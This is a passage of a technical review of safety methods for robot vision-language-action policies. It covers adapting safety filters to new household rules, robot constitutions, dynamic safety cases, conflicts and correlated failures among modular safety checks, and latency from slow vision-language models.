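Comparing figures from different benchmarks can be very misleading. π0.5 collided with something in 83 percent of SafeLIBERO episodes, when its training had never required it to avoid anything. It did so in only 2.7 percent of Cui and colleagues' easiest tests with clutter, after training on thousands of detours. In Fan and colleagues' tests, which add no obstacles but count small disturbances, it broke a rule in 22 percent of episodes. AEGIS's collision rate of 31 percent therefore does not show that it is worse than a policy trained on safe demonstrations, because its tests placed obstacles to cause collisions and the policy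 it protected had not been trained to avoid them.

The costs also measure different things. Each unit of cost is a tenth of a second spent too close to an obstacle for the wheeled robot, and a violation such as a collision or a disturbed object in the simulated houses. The most reliable comparisons use the same measure for the same policy before and after a change.

The changes also differ in difficulty. Repainting a wall does not change which movements are safe, so a policy only has to ignore the paint. A new obstacle requires a different movement, but it is still the kind of hazard that AEGIS was built to handle. A new kind of hazard, such as a hot pan that looks cold, requires a component to recognize a danger that its designers may never have considered. The refusal tests come closest to this case, but they evaluated models that judge pictures, not a safety component controlling a robot.

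## What happens when the safety requirements change?

Unlike new paint or new obstacles, which change what a robot sees, a requirement shift changes what counts as safe. Suppose a robot has carried coffee across a desk for months, sometimes over an open laptop, and the family now decides that it must not carry liquids over electronics. The camera images can be identical to last week's, but some of them now show unsafe behavior.

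A new safety rule makes old training data misleading. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of a robot carrying a cup, and the cup passes over a laptop in 60 of them. If the new rule forbids this, those 60 recordings are now examples of violations, though they are still labeled safe. A network that learned the old labels well will classify such motions as safe with high confidence, and training it on more recordings labeled the old way would only strengthen the error.

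More training cannot solve the whole problem, because two families can have identical desks but different rules. A network whose only input is the camera image must give both families the same answer, so it will be wrong for one of them. Developers must either train a separate network for each family or give one network the rule as a second input.

### Training the rule into the policy

SafeVLA, the policy trained with a budget for violations, has no such input for its constraints. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the reward r(l, sₜ) depends on the instruction l, but each cost c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ) depends only on the robot's situation and action. The same penalties therefore apply during every task. This suits a hazard such as a lit stove, which is always dangerous, but it means a family cannot add a new constraint by telling the robot about it.

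To add the coffee rule, developers would need to define a new cost, such as 1 for every step in which a container of liquid is above an electronic device. They would also need simulated houses with full cups and laptops in awkward places, and a simulator that detects the violation. They would then retrain the policy and test every old hazard again, because the same network weights handle every hazard. For example, a robot that has learned to swing a mug around a laptop may hit the vase beside it. ShieldVLA would need a new question in its danger rubric, followed by the same retraining and tests.

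Adding the rule to a VLA's instruction would take much less work, but *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* gives two examples in which this failed with the VLA π0.5. In one, the simulated arm was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way. In the other, the arm was told to open a drawer without touching anything else, but it put the bowl on top of the drawer. It probably failed because the training demonstrations contained no such constraints. Two examples do not establish a failure rate, but they fit the finding in *LIBERO-Plus* that VLAs rely on instructions less than expected.

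### Showing a filter what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) introduces a latent safety filter that accepts a new constraint while the robot is running. The user supplies a picture of an unwanted result, and the filter keeps the robot away from situations that resemble it.

Two images can have similar latent states for reasons unrelated to danger, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, called a projector, to keep the features that matter for failure. The filter compares the projected versions of the current state and the picture by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The filter treats a state as a failure if its similarity to the picture reaches a threshold.

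Conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to decide when to ask a question, sets the threshold from pairs of images that the user has labeled as showing the same failure. It guarantees that a new matching pair from the same source will reach the threshold with at least a chosen probability.

This guarantee covers recognizing a failure, but the filter must also predict failures. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's data, treats each as the forbidden outcome, and learns a reachability value V(z; z_c), where z is the current latent state and z_c represents the chosen image. Agrawal and colleagues apply the calibrated threshold to this learned value, assuming its errors are small.

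In tests on a simulated car with 50 different constraint pictures, the adaptable filter's learned safety policy kept the car out of the forbidden area from 92.4 percent of the starting points where this was possible, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter trained for one fixed area. However, the adaptable filter mistook unsafe states for safe ones more often (8.2 percent compared with 4.1 percent). Without the projector, this error rate rose to 48 percent.

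New calibration examples can also change the size of the forbidden area without retraining. With examples for a radius of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 meters, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 meters, respectively. Even so, the car entered the area from 8 to 12 percent of the starting points.

Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush while a person controlled it. They replayed 30 sweeps toward regions that pictures marked as forbidden, and the chocolates came too close to those regions in less than 2 percent of the recorded states. They also used a picture of a region between two of those covered by three fixed filters. AnySafe classified that region as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

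All these constraints concern position. The projector was trained on the coordinates of the car or the chocolates, so it treats two images as similar when things are in the same places. A family that supplies a picture of a mug above a laptop would also want protection for a tablet at the other end of the desk. A projector trained on position would probably not match the tablet to that picture, and it might still treat the laptop's old spot as unsafe after someone moves the laptop. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method adapts only to images seen in the world model's training and that it needs many labels.

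### Giving a learned filter the rule in words

Words can express a general rule more easily than a picture can. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses part of π0.5 to combine camera images, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, how far its gripper is open, and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" into one list of numbers. A critic uses this list and a proposed action to estimate the reachability value under that constraint. If the value is too low, the filter generates other actions and, among those the critic rates as safe, chooses the one closest to the original.

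The paper compares this filter with specialized filters, one for each object, in 50 simulated scenes per task. Each cell gives task success, then the share of episodes with a forbidden collision. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | No filter | Specialized filters | One filter with the rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 100%, 76% | 54%, 56% | 40%, 46% |
| Wiping a table | 62%, 84% | 6%, 58% | 6%, 72% |

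The single filter was safer than the specialized ones in one task and less safe in the other. Neither approach is close to ready for household use, because collisions remained common and the robot almost stopped wiping. Better vision would not prevent every collision. When the simulator supplied exact positions, the single filter still allowed collisions in 46 percent of block-placing episodes, although the collision rate for wiping fell to 48 percent.

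Results were better when the constraint instead specified which block the robot had to grasp next. Without the filter, the controller always reached for the wrong block first. With the filter, the robot grasped only correct blocks in 80 percent of three-block episodes but completed the stack in 52 percent.

Another test checked whether the filter avoids only the object named in the constraint or avoids every object. A controller steered the arm toward the named object in some runs and toward an unnamed one in others. While placing blocks, the arm touched the named object in 26 percent of runs and the unnamed one in 74 percent. With objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, it touched the named object in 52 percent and the unnamed one in 60 percent. The filter could still take the new names as input, but they made little difference to what the arm touched.

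Results were more encouraging for new colors in the block task, where the robot still grasped only correct blocks in 82 percent of episodes. When the instruction asked for a colored cube but the scene contained only cylinders, the robot chose the cylinder of the right color in 64 percent of episodes, which may or may not be the right response, depending on what the person meant.

These tests change the names, colors and shapes but keep a familiar kind of constraint. "Do not carry liquids over electronics" is a different kind, because it depends on what the robot is holding and where one object is relative to another. The family could tell the filter to avoid the laptop, but then the robot could not close or dust it until someone changed the instruction.

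### Recalculating the safe set

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* describes a system that relies less on learning and more on calculation. A pretrained detector finds whatever a person describes in the camera image and draws a box around it. The system uses depth measurements to locate the box on the floor plan, then adds that area to the places a wheeled robot must avoid. It then recalculates the reachability value from the robot's equations of motion. The calculation starts from the previous solution, which saves time because a new zone mostly affects the values near it.

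In one simulated home, an update took 3 seconds. The robot stayed out of an exercise area when the command came early enough, but a command 12 seconds into the run came too late, so the safety controller could only move the robot out of the area as fast as possible. A family could have the same problem with the coffee rule if someone announces it while the mug is above the laptop.

Recalculating the safe set worked better than giving the new zones only to the robot's planner. Without the recalculation, the planner violated a constraint or hit an obstacle in both simulated homes and in the real test with caution tape. With the complete system, the robot avoided the tape but took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for a planner that drove through the taped area.

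A new kind of constraint requires no retraining here, provided the detector can interpret the description. Vague wording can make the forbidden area far too large. The area was 0.83 times its true size when the command named the floor mat and weights, but 4.04 times its true size when the command said "exercise station". "Electronics" is similarly vague and could make the whole desk forbidden.

The update rule also adds zones but never removes them. That works for a permanent ban on driving over a rug, but not for the coffee rule, which should apply only while the robot is holding a liquid. A robot arm would need a three-dimensional version of the map. Brunke and colleagues' filter already builds three-dimensional zones above objects, so an engineer could combine the two ideas.

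### Written rules and robot constitutions

In a modular design, the family's rule could be added as a line to a text that a language model uses to check plans. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a text a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The model receives the constitution, an image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and checks whether the instruction breaks a rule. Sermanet and colleagues argue that each place needs its own rules. For example, factory robots may need to freeze when people approach, while hospital robots need to work near people.

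Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their rules automatically. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices and had a model propose a dangerous addition to each, such as a small child beside the robot. An image generator added it to the photograph, and the first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene and rules against the unsafe ones.

They also used a language model to amend rules. The model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, adds an exception, and repeats the process. For the coffee rule, the situation might involve an electric kettle, an appliance that the robot has to pour water into. The rule would then need an exception for devices designed to hold liquid.

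The ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model's verdicts match human judgments. It includes altered photographs, situations based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues report a top score of 84.3 percent, which averages the best constitution's scores of 87.7 percent in normal use and 80.9 percent when the model was prompted to swap its ideas of good and bad. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 83.6 percent in normal use without a constitution, but the comparison is loose because it then had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable instead of whether it broke a rule.

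The results in normal use also show what happens when someone edits the rules:

| Constitution | Original | After 1 round of amendments | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |

Amendments improved the 32-rule constitution but made Asimov's laws less accurate. One round of amendments lowered the longest constitution's score by 5 points, though later rounds raised it again. Each round can change many rules, so adding one rule about coffee would probably have a smaller effect. Even so, engineers cannot assume that an edit affects only the cases it mentions, because the model processes all the rules together. They should retest the whole constitution after an edit, but they do not have to retrain anything.

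### Recognizing where a rule applies

A correct rule protects people only if the robot recognizes the situations it describes. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand. It also refused to let someone cut a banana, because it applied a rule about fragile items. The rule was reasonably worded, but the model misjudged what it covered.

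ASIMOV scores may overstate this kind of recognition. Sermanet and colleagues note that a model can often judge the automatically generated instructions without looking at the image, so they added a smaller, hand-made set that can't be judged without it. For example, "place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the image shows.

Tests that depend on the image give lower scores. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* gave eleven vision-language models 500 simulated images and a rule naming objects to avoid. Half the images showed a violation, such as a toppled bottle. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, but it detected only 56.4 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the other images. Several models approved nearly every image. Short sequences of images did not help; the Gemini model then detected only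 37.6 percent of the violations.

To apply the coffee rule, a model has to identify what the robot is holding and what is nearby. In the same set of tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified the held object in 74.2 percent of images and the object closest to the gripper in 73.0 percent. If these errors were independent, it would get both right 0.742 × 0.730 = 54 percent of the time. It would also have to determine whether an opaque mug is full and whether a closed leather case contains a tablet.

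This weakness affects both designs. A learned filter that receives the rule in words must connect "electronics" to objects in the image, and RoboGuard's logical check is reliable only if the constraints and map it receives are accurate. The modular design makes the fault easier to find and repair. If the rule is right but the system misses tablets, engineers can replace the detector or let the family list its devices. With a single network, they can see that the mug crossed the tablet but not which part of the process failed.

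### What happens to the earlier evidence

Engineers normally justify a robot's release with a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to tests, proofs and other evidence. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) points out that this argument can become wrong or obsolete once the system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* proposes that engineers instead keep the argument up to date during operation, and gives an example from aviation.

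The coffee rule shows which parts of the argument need attention. Suppose engineers add the rule to a modular design and leave the other components alone:

| Earlier evidence | Status after the new rule |
|---|---|
| Proof that the arm stays out of marked zones | Still valid if a safe command exists despite the extra zones |
| Tests of recognizing people and furniture | Still valid |
| Tests of recognizing liquids and electronics | Possibly missing, because no earlier rule needed them |
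| Results for complete tasks | Out of date wherever the new zones change the robot's path |

If engineers retrain a single network instead, earlier tests no longer directly support its safety, because engineers ran them on a network with different weights. Kim and colleagues argue that an advantage of modularity is that engineers can update one check without retraining the rest. They do not test this claim, and their own design limits it. Their decision gate may approve a plan because the action gate can keep the robot at a safe distance. Changing the action gate's limits would therefore make earlier tests of the decision gate unreliable, even if the decision gate stayed the same.

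Replacing the vision-language model would have wider effects. The new model might recognize tablets better and wet-floor signs worse, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for every rule that depends on it. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem for groups of vehicles or robots that change their configuration during use. In its approach, engineers specify the safety argument in modules beforehand to support a new assessment after each change.

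Evidence from daily use can then update the safety argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements taken during operation to the risk assessment behind a safety case, using an aircraft that taxis by itself as the example. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to revise an earlier probability using counts of events during operation, and then update the estimated risk of the whole system with the revised figure.

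A safety case that counts tests from before a rule change can understate the risk. Suppose the robot passed 200 carrying tests before release, then broke the coffee rule twice in its first 50 trips under the new rule. A simple Bayesian estimate of the risk per trip is (violations + 1) / (trips + 2). Counting all 250 trips gives 3/252, or 1.2 percent. But the 200 early tests never checked whether a cup crossed a laptop. Excluding them gives 3/52, or 5.8 percent, which is almost five times as high.

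In the method from *ACCESS* (2024), an automatic evaluation checks whether the updated argument still holds. The evaluation never takes control of the robot, but the robot can use the result to return to a safe state. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which covers robots that share a workspace with people, notes that there is little practical experience with any of this.

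Violations are also hard to count in a home, because the robot may not detect its own. If its vision model fails to recognize a full mug, the robot may carry it over the laptop and record the trip as safe. Each such mistake would then add false support to the safety case, unless a separate sensor or a family member reports it.

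## What can go wrong between parts that each work?

Some faults appear only when the parts run together, so testing each part separately can't reveal them. A filter can steer the robot correctly around a vase but leave it somewhere its policy can't continue from. Separate limits can together rule out every movement, and checks can all miss the same hazard or warn too late. Most of the measurements below concern collisions in robots with a separate safety filter.

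### When a correct detour leaves the robot lost

A policy trained by imitation works best in situations that resemble its demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration carries a sponge straight to a basket, keeping it 10 centimeters above the table. When someone puts a tall carton in the way, the filter lifts the robot's hand to 30 centimeters to clear it. The filter has worked as intended, but the cameras now show the table from a height absent from the training data. The policy may hover, drift away or head back toward the carton, while the filter keeps preventing collisions. Any separate filter can cause this intervention-induced shift, whether engineers wrote the filter or trained it. SafeVLA avoids the shift because no filter corrects its finished policy.

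*VLSA* reports this fault in its own filter, AEGIS. The arm sometimes avoided the obstacle and then failed the task, for example after rising to heights that were rare in the policy's training data. This may explain why task success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent on the longest simulated tasks when the filter could correct both the position and the rotation of the hand, even though collision-free episodes rose from 16.5 to 59.8 percent. On the three groups of shorter tasks, success rose by 9 to 23 percentage points.

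Long tasks fit this explanation because the filter has more chances to intervene and the policy has more left to do afterwards. However, *VLSA* does not count how many failures came from unfamiliar positions. Task length also can't be the whole cause, because success on the same long tasks rose from 35.8 to 43.8 percent when the hand could move but not turn.

One remedy is to give the robot a route back to its original path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks whether an obstacle blocks the short sequence of movements a VLA predicts. If so, a filter compares a route to the left of the obstacle with one to the right. Each route marks where the detour starts, where the hand has passed the obstacle, and where it rejoins the original path. The filter then prefers actions that follow the better route,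 while keeping the limit on collisions strict.

The share of episodes completed without a collision was only slightly higher than with AEGIS, rising from 47.2 to 49.7 percent overall and from 21.3 to 22.5 percent on the long tasks. The percentages are consistent with 80 episodes per group of tasks, in which case the gain on long tasks was one episode. Guiding the robot back to its planned path helps only if the policy can resume control there.

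### Teaching the policy more than one way to do a task

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) change the demonstrations instead of the filter. Their method, InteR-VLA, trains the policy on several ways of completing a task, so that a detour is more likely to lead to a situation similar to those it saw in training.

A short proof explains when this should help. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_new the distribution in the new ones, and p_filter the distribution the robot meets when the filter is running. The distance D between two distributions is the total absolute difference between them, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. If a fraction β of the demonstrations are new, then

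D(mixture, p_filter) ≤ (1 − β) D(p₀, p_filter) + β D(p_new, p_filter)

If the new demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to what the robot will meet, adding them brings the training data closer. In the main experiments, 150 of 200 demonstrations were new, so β, the share of new demonstrations, was 0.75. If the distance were 1.6 for the ordinary demonstrations and 0.8 for the new ones, the mixture's distance would be at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0.

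Developers can't check the condition in advance, because p_filter depends on the policy, the filter and the room. The proof also treats p_filter as fixed, although retraining the policy would change it. And better coverage doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes its task, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

Huang and colleagues collected the new demonstrations in two ways. For the "Diverse" set, a person guided the arm along curved paths or paths shifted left or right, with nothing blocking the direct route. For the "Multi" set, an obstacle blocked the direct route, and the person guided the arm over it or around either side. A third set contained only ordinary, direct movements. Each set combined the same 50 ordinary demonstrations with 150 more, so every policy had the same amount of data.

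The tests used a real Franka arm, two tasks and two VLAs, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The filter followed the AEGIS design. The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision, out of 20 runs per condition. Figures in parentheses also include runs it finished despite a collision.

| Task and policy | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Diverse, with filter | Multi, with filter |
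|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 0% (30%) | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 0% (35%) | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Closing a drawer, π0.5 | 0% (45%) | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Closing a drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% (70%) | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The arm collided in every run without the filter and in none with it. The paper's headline improvement, from 0 to 90 percent, therefore combines the effects of the filter and the new demonstrations. The last three columns show the effect of the demonstrations alone, which is still large.

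The first two columns show how the filter affected policies with ordinary training. Without the filter, π0.5 finished 30 and 45 percent of its runs but hit things along the way. When the filter stopped it from hitting things, it finished only 5 percent. GR00T N1.5's completion rate fell by 30 percentage points on the drawer task but not on the sponge task, so the loss depends on the policy and the task.

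Huang and colleagues then tested environment shifts by changing the obstacle. They made it twice as wide, 1.3 times as tall, or both. In other tests, they replaced it with an unfamiliar type or put it outside the area used in training. The filter still prevented every collision, and both new sets of demonstrations beat the ordinary one by at least 20 points in every setting. In two harder scenes, one with two obstacles and one with an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object, π0.5 safely finished at least 55 percent of runs with either new set, compared with 0 and 5 percent with the ordinary demonstrations.

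Variety mattered more than quantity. π0.5 safely finished the sponge task in 60 percent of runs with 50 added Multi demonstrations and in 50 percent with 50 added Diverse ones, but in only 5 percent with 150 added ordinary ones. The benefit also carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 Multi demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task safely closed the drawer in 65 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent after ordinary training. Developers may not need varied demonstrations of every chore, although two tasks on one table are weak evidence for a whole household.

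Another test removed the filter from the retrained π0.5 policies. The share of collision-free runs on the sponge task fell from 100 percent to 80 percent for Diverse and 65 percent for Multi. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50 and 35 percent. Oddly, Multi did worse even though its demonstrations showed how to avoid an obstacle and Diverse's never had one in the way, but each gap is only three runs out of 20. This is one of the few experiments that compare learned avoidance with a separate filter under the same change, and the filter was clearly safer.

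Developers can also train the policy to work with the filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that teach the policy to produce the filter's corrected actions itself, which should make large corrections rarer. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trains a four-legged robot with the filter running and accounts for how the filter changes each action. When the training calculation ignored that effect, success in a strongly altered simulated environment fell from 61.4 to 6.2 percent.

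This kind of training weakens one argument for modularity. If a policy has learned to work with a particular filter, engineers can't replace the filter without testing the pair again, and perhaps retraining the policy. Huang and colleagues' demonstrations don't depend on the details of a filter, so they leave engineers freer to replace it.

### Braking on the planned path

A filter can avoid the shift if it changes only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called PACS. It turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path and calculates everywhere a nearby person could be in the next moments, given limits on human speed and measurement error. Before each small step, PACS checks that the robot could take the step and then brake to a halt on the same path without endangering the person. If the check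 fails, the robot carries out the last braking plan that passed.

The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the robot moves slowly or quickly. When the person moves away, the robot continues from a position covered by the policy's training.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm finished 80 percent of its runs with PACS and 43 percent with a CBF filter, which often pushed it into positions it did not recover from. Without any filter, it finished 77 percent but broke the safety limits 67 percent of the time. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, where contact was not allowed, PACS averaged 69 percent success and the CBF filter averaged 4 percent.

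A robot that can only brake can't get past a fixed obstacle. If a vase stands on its planned path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary policies hit the obstacle every time, so a robot that could only brake would have been stuck in every run. A household robot probably needs to brake for a passing person and go around a vase, so another component has to tell the two apart.

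### When separate limits leave no permitted action

Suppose a robot 0.5 meters wide has to pass through a 1.2-meter gap between two chairs. The perception monitor enlarges each chair by 0.15 meters in case the estimated position is wrong. The decision gate, which checks plans, requires another 0.15 meters on each side, and the action gate, which limits motor commands, adds 0.10 meters. The robot needs 0.5 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.3 meters, so it does not go through. If all three margins guard against the same uncertainty about the chairs, the largest would be enough, and the robot would need only 0.8 meters.

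Limits can also contradict each other. In the earlier example, an arm 8 centimeters from a glass, with a margin of 5 centimeters and a gain of 10 per second, may approach the glass at no more than 0.3 meters per second. Now a person's hand, 7 centimeters behind the arm, approaches it at 0.6 meters per second. With the same margin and gain, that gap may shrink at no more than 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 meters per second, so the arm must move toward the glass at 0.4 meters per second or faster. The arm can satisfy either limit alone but not both, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution unless the arm can escape sideways.

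Designers have to decide what happens then. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* stops the arm, which in this example would spare the glass but violate the limit that protects the person. Most people would rather lose the glass, but a filter that treats all distances alike can't give the person priority.

Designers can rule out some conflicts in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) covers cases like this one, in which several limits act along the same direction. For systems with linear equations of motion, it shows how to choose gains that keep a permitted command available throughout a defined region. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows how to construct compatible limits for nonlinear systems and analyzes how those limits reduce normal performance.

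To keep caution from accumulating, Kim and colleagues propose that only the gate that can enforce a limit most precisely should enforce it, as in their example of the hot pan. Between the chairs, the action gate would apply a single margin of 0.15 meters, and the decision gate would add none.

An experiment on groups of robots supports the principle behind this idea, though Kim and colleagues have not tested the idea itself. When two robots must keep apart, they share the work of avoiding each other. An equal split can fail if one of them is hemmed in by others and has no permitted command left, while its neighbor has plenty of room. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) calculate at each step how to divide the work so that the worst-placed robot has as much slack as possible.

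In simulations of robots with different capabilities and the same safety limits, better allocation cut the share of control steps at which some robot had no permitted command from 51.0 to 6.2 percent. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. A filter that controlled all the robots centrally still found no solution in 5.6 percent of steps, so better allocation removed most of the conflicts caused by dividing the work, but not those caused by the situation itself.

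Assigning a limit to only one gate also removes a backup. If the action gate has the wrong position for a chair, the decision gate no longer adds extra margin to compensate. That backup would have helped less if the two gates tend to make the same mistakes.

### When two checks miss the same hazard

Suppose two checks each miss 1 percent of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent of the time. If each has a miss rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the formula is:

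P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307. In 100,000 hazards, the pair would miss about 307 instead of 10. When the first check misses a hazard, the second would also miss it about 31 percent of the time.

At these values, reducing the correlation helps more than improving the checks. Halving both miss rates to 0.5 percent, with the correlation still at 0.3, would lower the joint rate to 0.15 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.1, with the miss rates still at 1 percent, would bring the joint rate down to 0.11 percent.

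Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for a pair of robot safety checks, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. Measurements on other models suggest that independence is a poor assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they share a developer or underlying architecture, or if both are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), by the insurance researchers Li, Sarna and Lin, found substantial joint risk where models share algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

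These results can't supply a value for the formula. A hazard check often has only two answers, safe or dangerous, so two checks that are both wrong always agree, and the agreement rate doesn't measure how often they err together. The trend is still worrying for modular designs, because an engineer who upgrades both a planner and its checker to the best available models may lower each one's error rate but make their errors more correlated. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure this shared risk.

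KNOWS, the safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, is deliberately not independent of π0.5, the policy it supervises. It uses π0.5's attention to choose which object not to treat as an obstacle. One attention head, a small part of the network, tends to focus on the object the arm is approaching. KNOWS adds up this head's attention to each object over recent images, adjusts for the object's size in the image, and removes the highest-scoring object from the list of obstacles. If that object's lead is too small, every object stays on the list.

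Suppose π0.5 misinterprets "bring me the mug" and reaches for a vase. Its attention will probably be on the vase, so KNOWS would stop protecting the vase just when the policy is about to grab it. The paper's data give some reason to expect the policy and the filter to fail together. In 80 episodes of long tasks, the researchers measured early attention on the correct object. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the higher value 89 percent of the time. The paper presents this as a useful sign of whether the robot will succeed, but it also means that the filter's information tends to be worst when the policy is failing. The rule about small leads helps when attention is scattered, but not when it is firmly on the wrong object.

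### When the warning comes late

KNOWS gains speed in exchange for this dependence. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, whereas a separate vision-language model is too slow to run at every control step. Filters that rely on such a model, including AEGIS, therefore tend to identify obstacles only once, at the start. To measure the effect of this limitation, the paper compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks.

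| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

A safety check that is independent and accurate at the start of an episode can offer almost no protection a few seconds later. With stationary obstacles, the fixed filter did somewhat better than KNOWS, most clearly on long tasks. When the obstacle moved for a second and a half during the episode, the filter lost nearly all its benefit.

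Each time the robot consults the slow model, it must either keep moving or stand still while it waits. Li and colleagues warn that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. Chen and Chandra (2026) compare reported delays in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. One earlier navigation system took 9.07 seconds per answer, and a second system took 1.75 seconds. At half a meter per second, a robot would travel about 4.5 meters during the longer delay. *TIC-VLA* (2026) describes a mode in which the robot avoids this by standing still while its model reasons. But a robot carrying a hot pan can't safely stop every few seconds, and a person may walk into a robot that has stopped.

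The alternative is to let the fast check run on its own and adjust it whenever the slow one finishes. In Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj, a CBF filter for a wheeled robot runs 60 times per second. About 12 times per second, a small vision-language model looks at a camera image and scores how much room the robot should leave. Each score takes 0.158 seconds on average, during which the robot can travel about 8 centimeters. A high score lowers the filter's gain, so the robot approaches more slowly and keeps farther away. In otherwise identical scenes, the robot left 1.55 meters around a person and 1.14 meters around a harmless object.

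If the slow model sends no new answer for 1.8 seconds, AlphaAdj discards the old score and relies on distance and speed alone. The timer starts when an answer arrives, so the image used for that answer can be almost 2 seconds old, and the robot may have moved a meter since it was taken. The fallback is the least cautious setting the system allows. With distance and speed alone, the robot left 0.96 meters around both people and objects, and in one test it hit people who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 meters per second. When it used the scores, it avoided everyone walking at 0.7 to 0.85 meters per second. A failed connection to the slow model therefore removes the extra protection for people, although it would be safer to assume that a person might be there.

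Faster models may also judge less well. On five matched pairs of images, AlphaAdj's small model scored people only 0.14 higher than objects, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6, which was too slow for this use, scored people 0.80 higher.

Another approach is to give an answer less weight as it ages. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a vision-language model picks the best of several paths for a robot moving through a city, but its choice arrives 1 to 2 seconds late. By then a fast planner has produced new paths, so the system favors those that resemble the chosen one, and this preference weakens exponentially as the choice ages. That works for choosing between two sides of a pavement, but a warning that a pan is hot should not lose weight in the same way, because the pan may still be hot long after the image was taken.

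Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits until the slower decision gate has finished. The robot with the hot pan, for example, could stay a meter away from anything that moves until the decision gate has determined whether it is a child or a curtain. But in a narrow kitchen, this rule could leave the robot without room to move.

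## Can a robot tell that its safety component is out of its depth?

Both designs can fail without any outward sign. A learned component may give a confident answer about a situation unlike anything in its training. A verified filter may keep solving its equations correctly when they no longer describe the robot. For example, a filter that assumes the robot can brake within half a meter will still approve commands on a wet floor, where braking takes a full meter.

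The learned component therefore needs a warning when its judgment becomes unreliable, while the verified filter needs one when an assumption behind its proof no longer holds. Kim and colleagues add that foundation models' own estimates of uncertainty are poorly calibrated under distribution shift, so those estimates won't be enough on their own. Most experiments so far monitor learned networks. A monitor for the braking assumption would instead compare the robot's measured motion with the motion its equations predict.

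### Unusual conditions and dangerous ones

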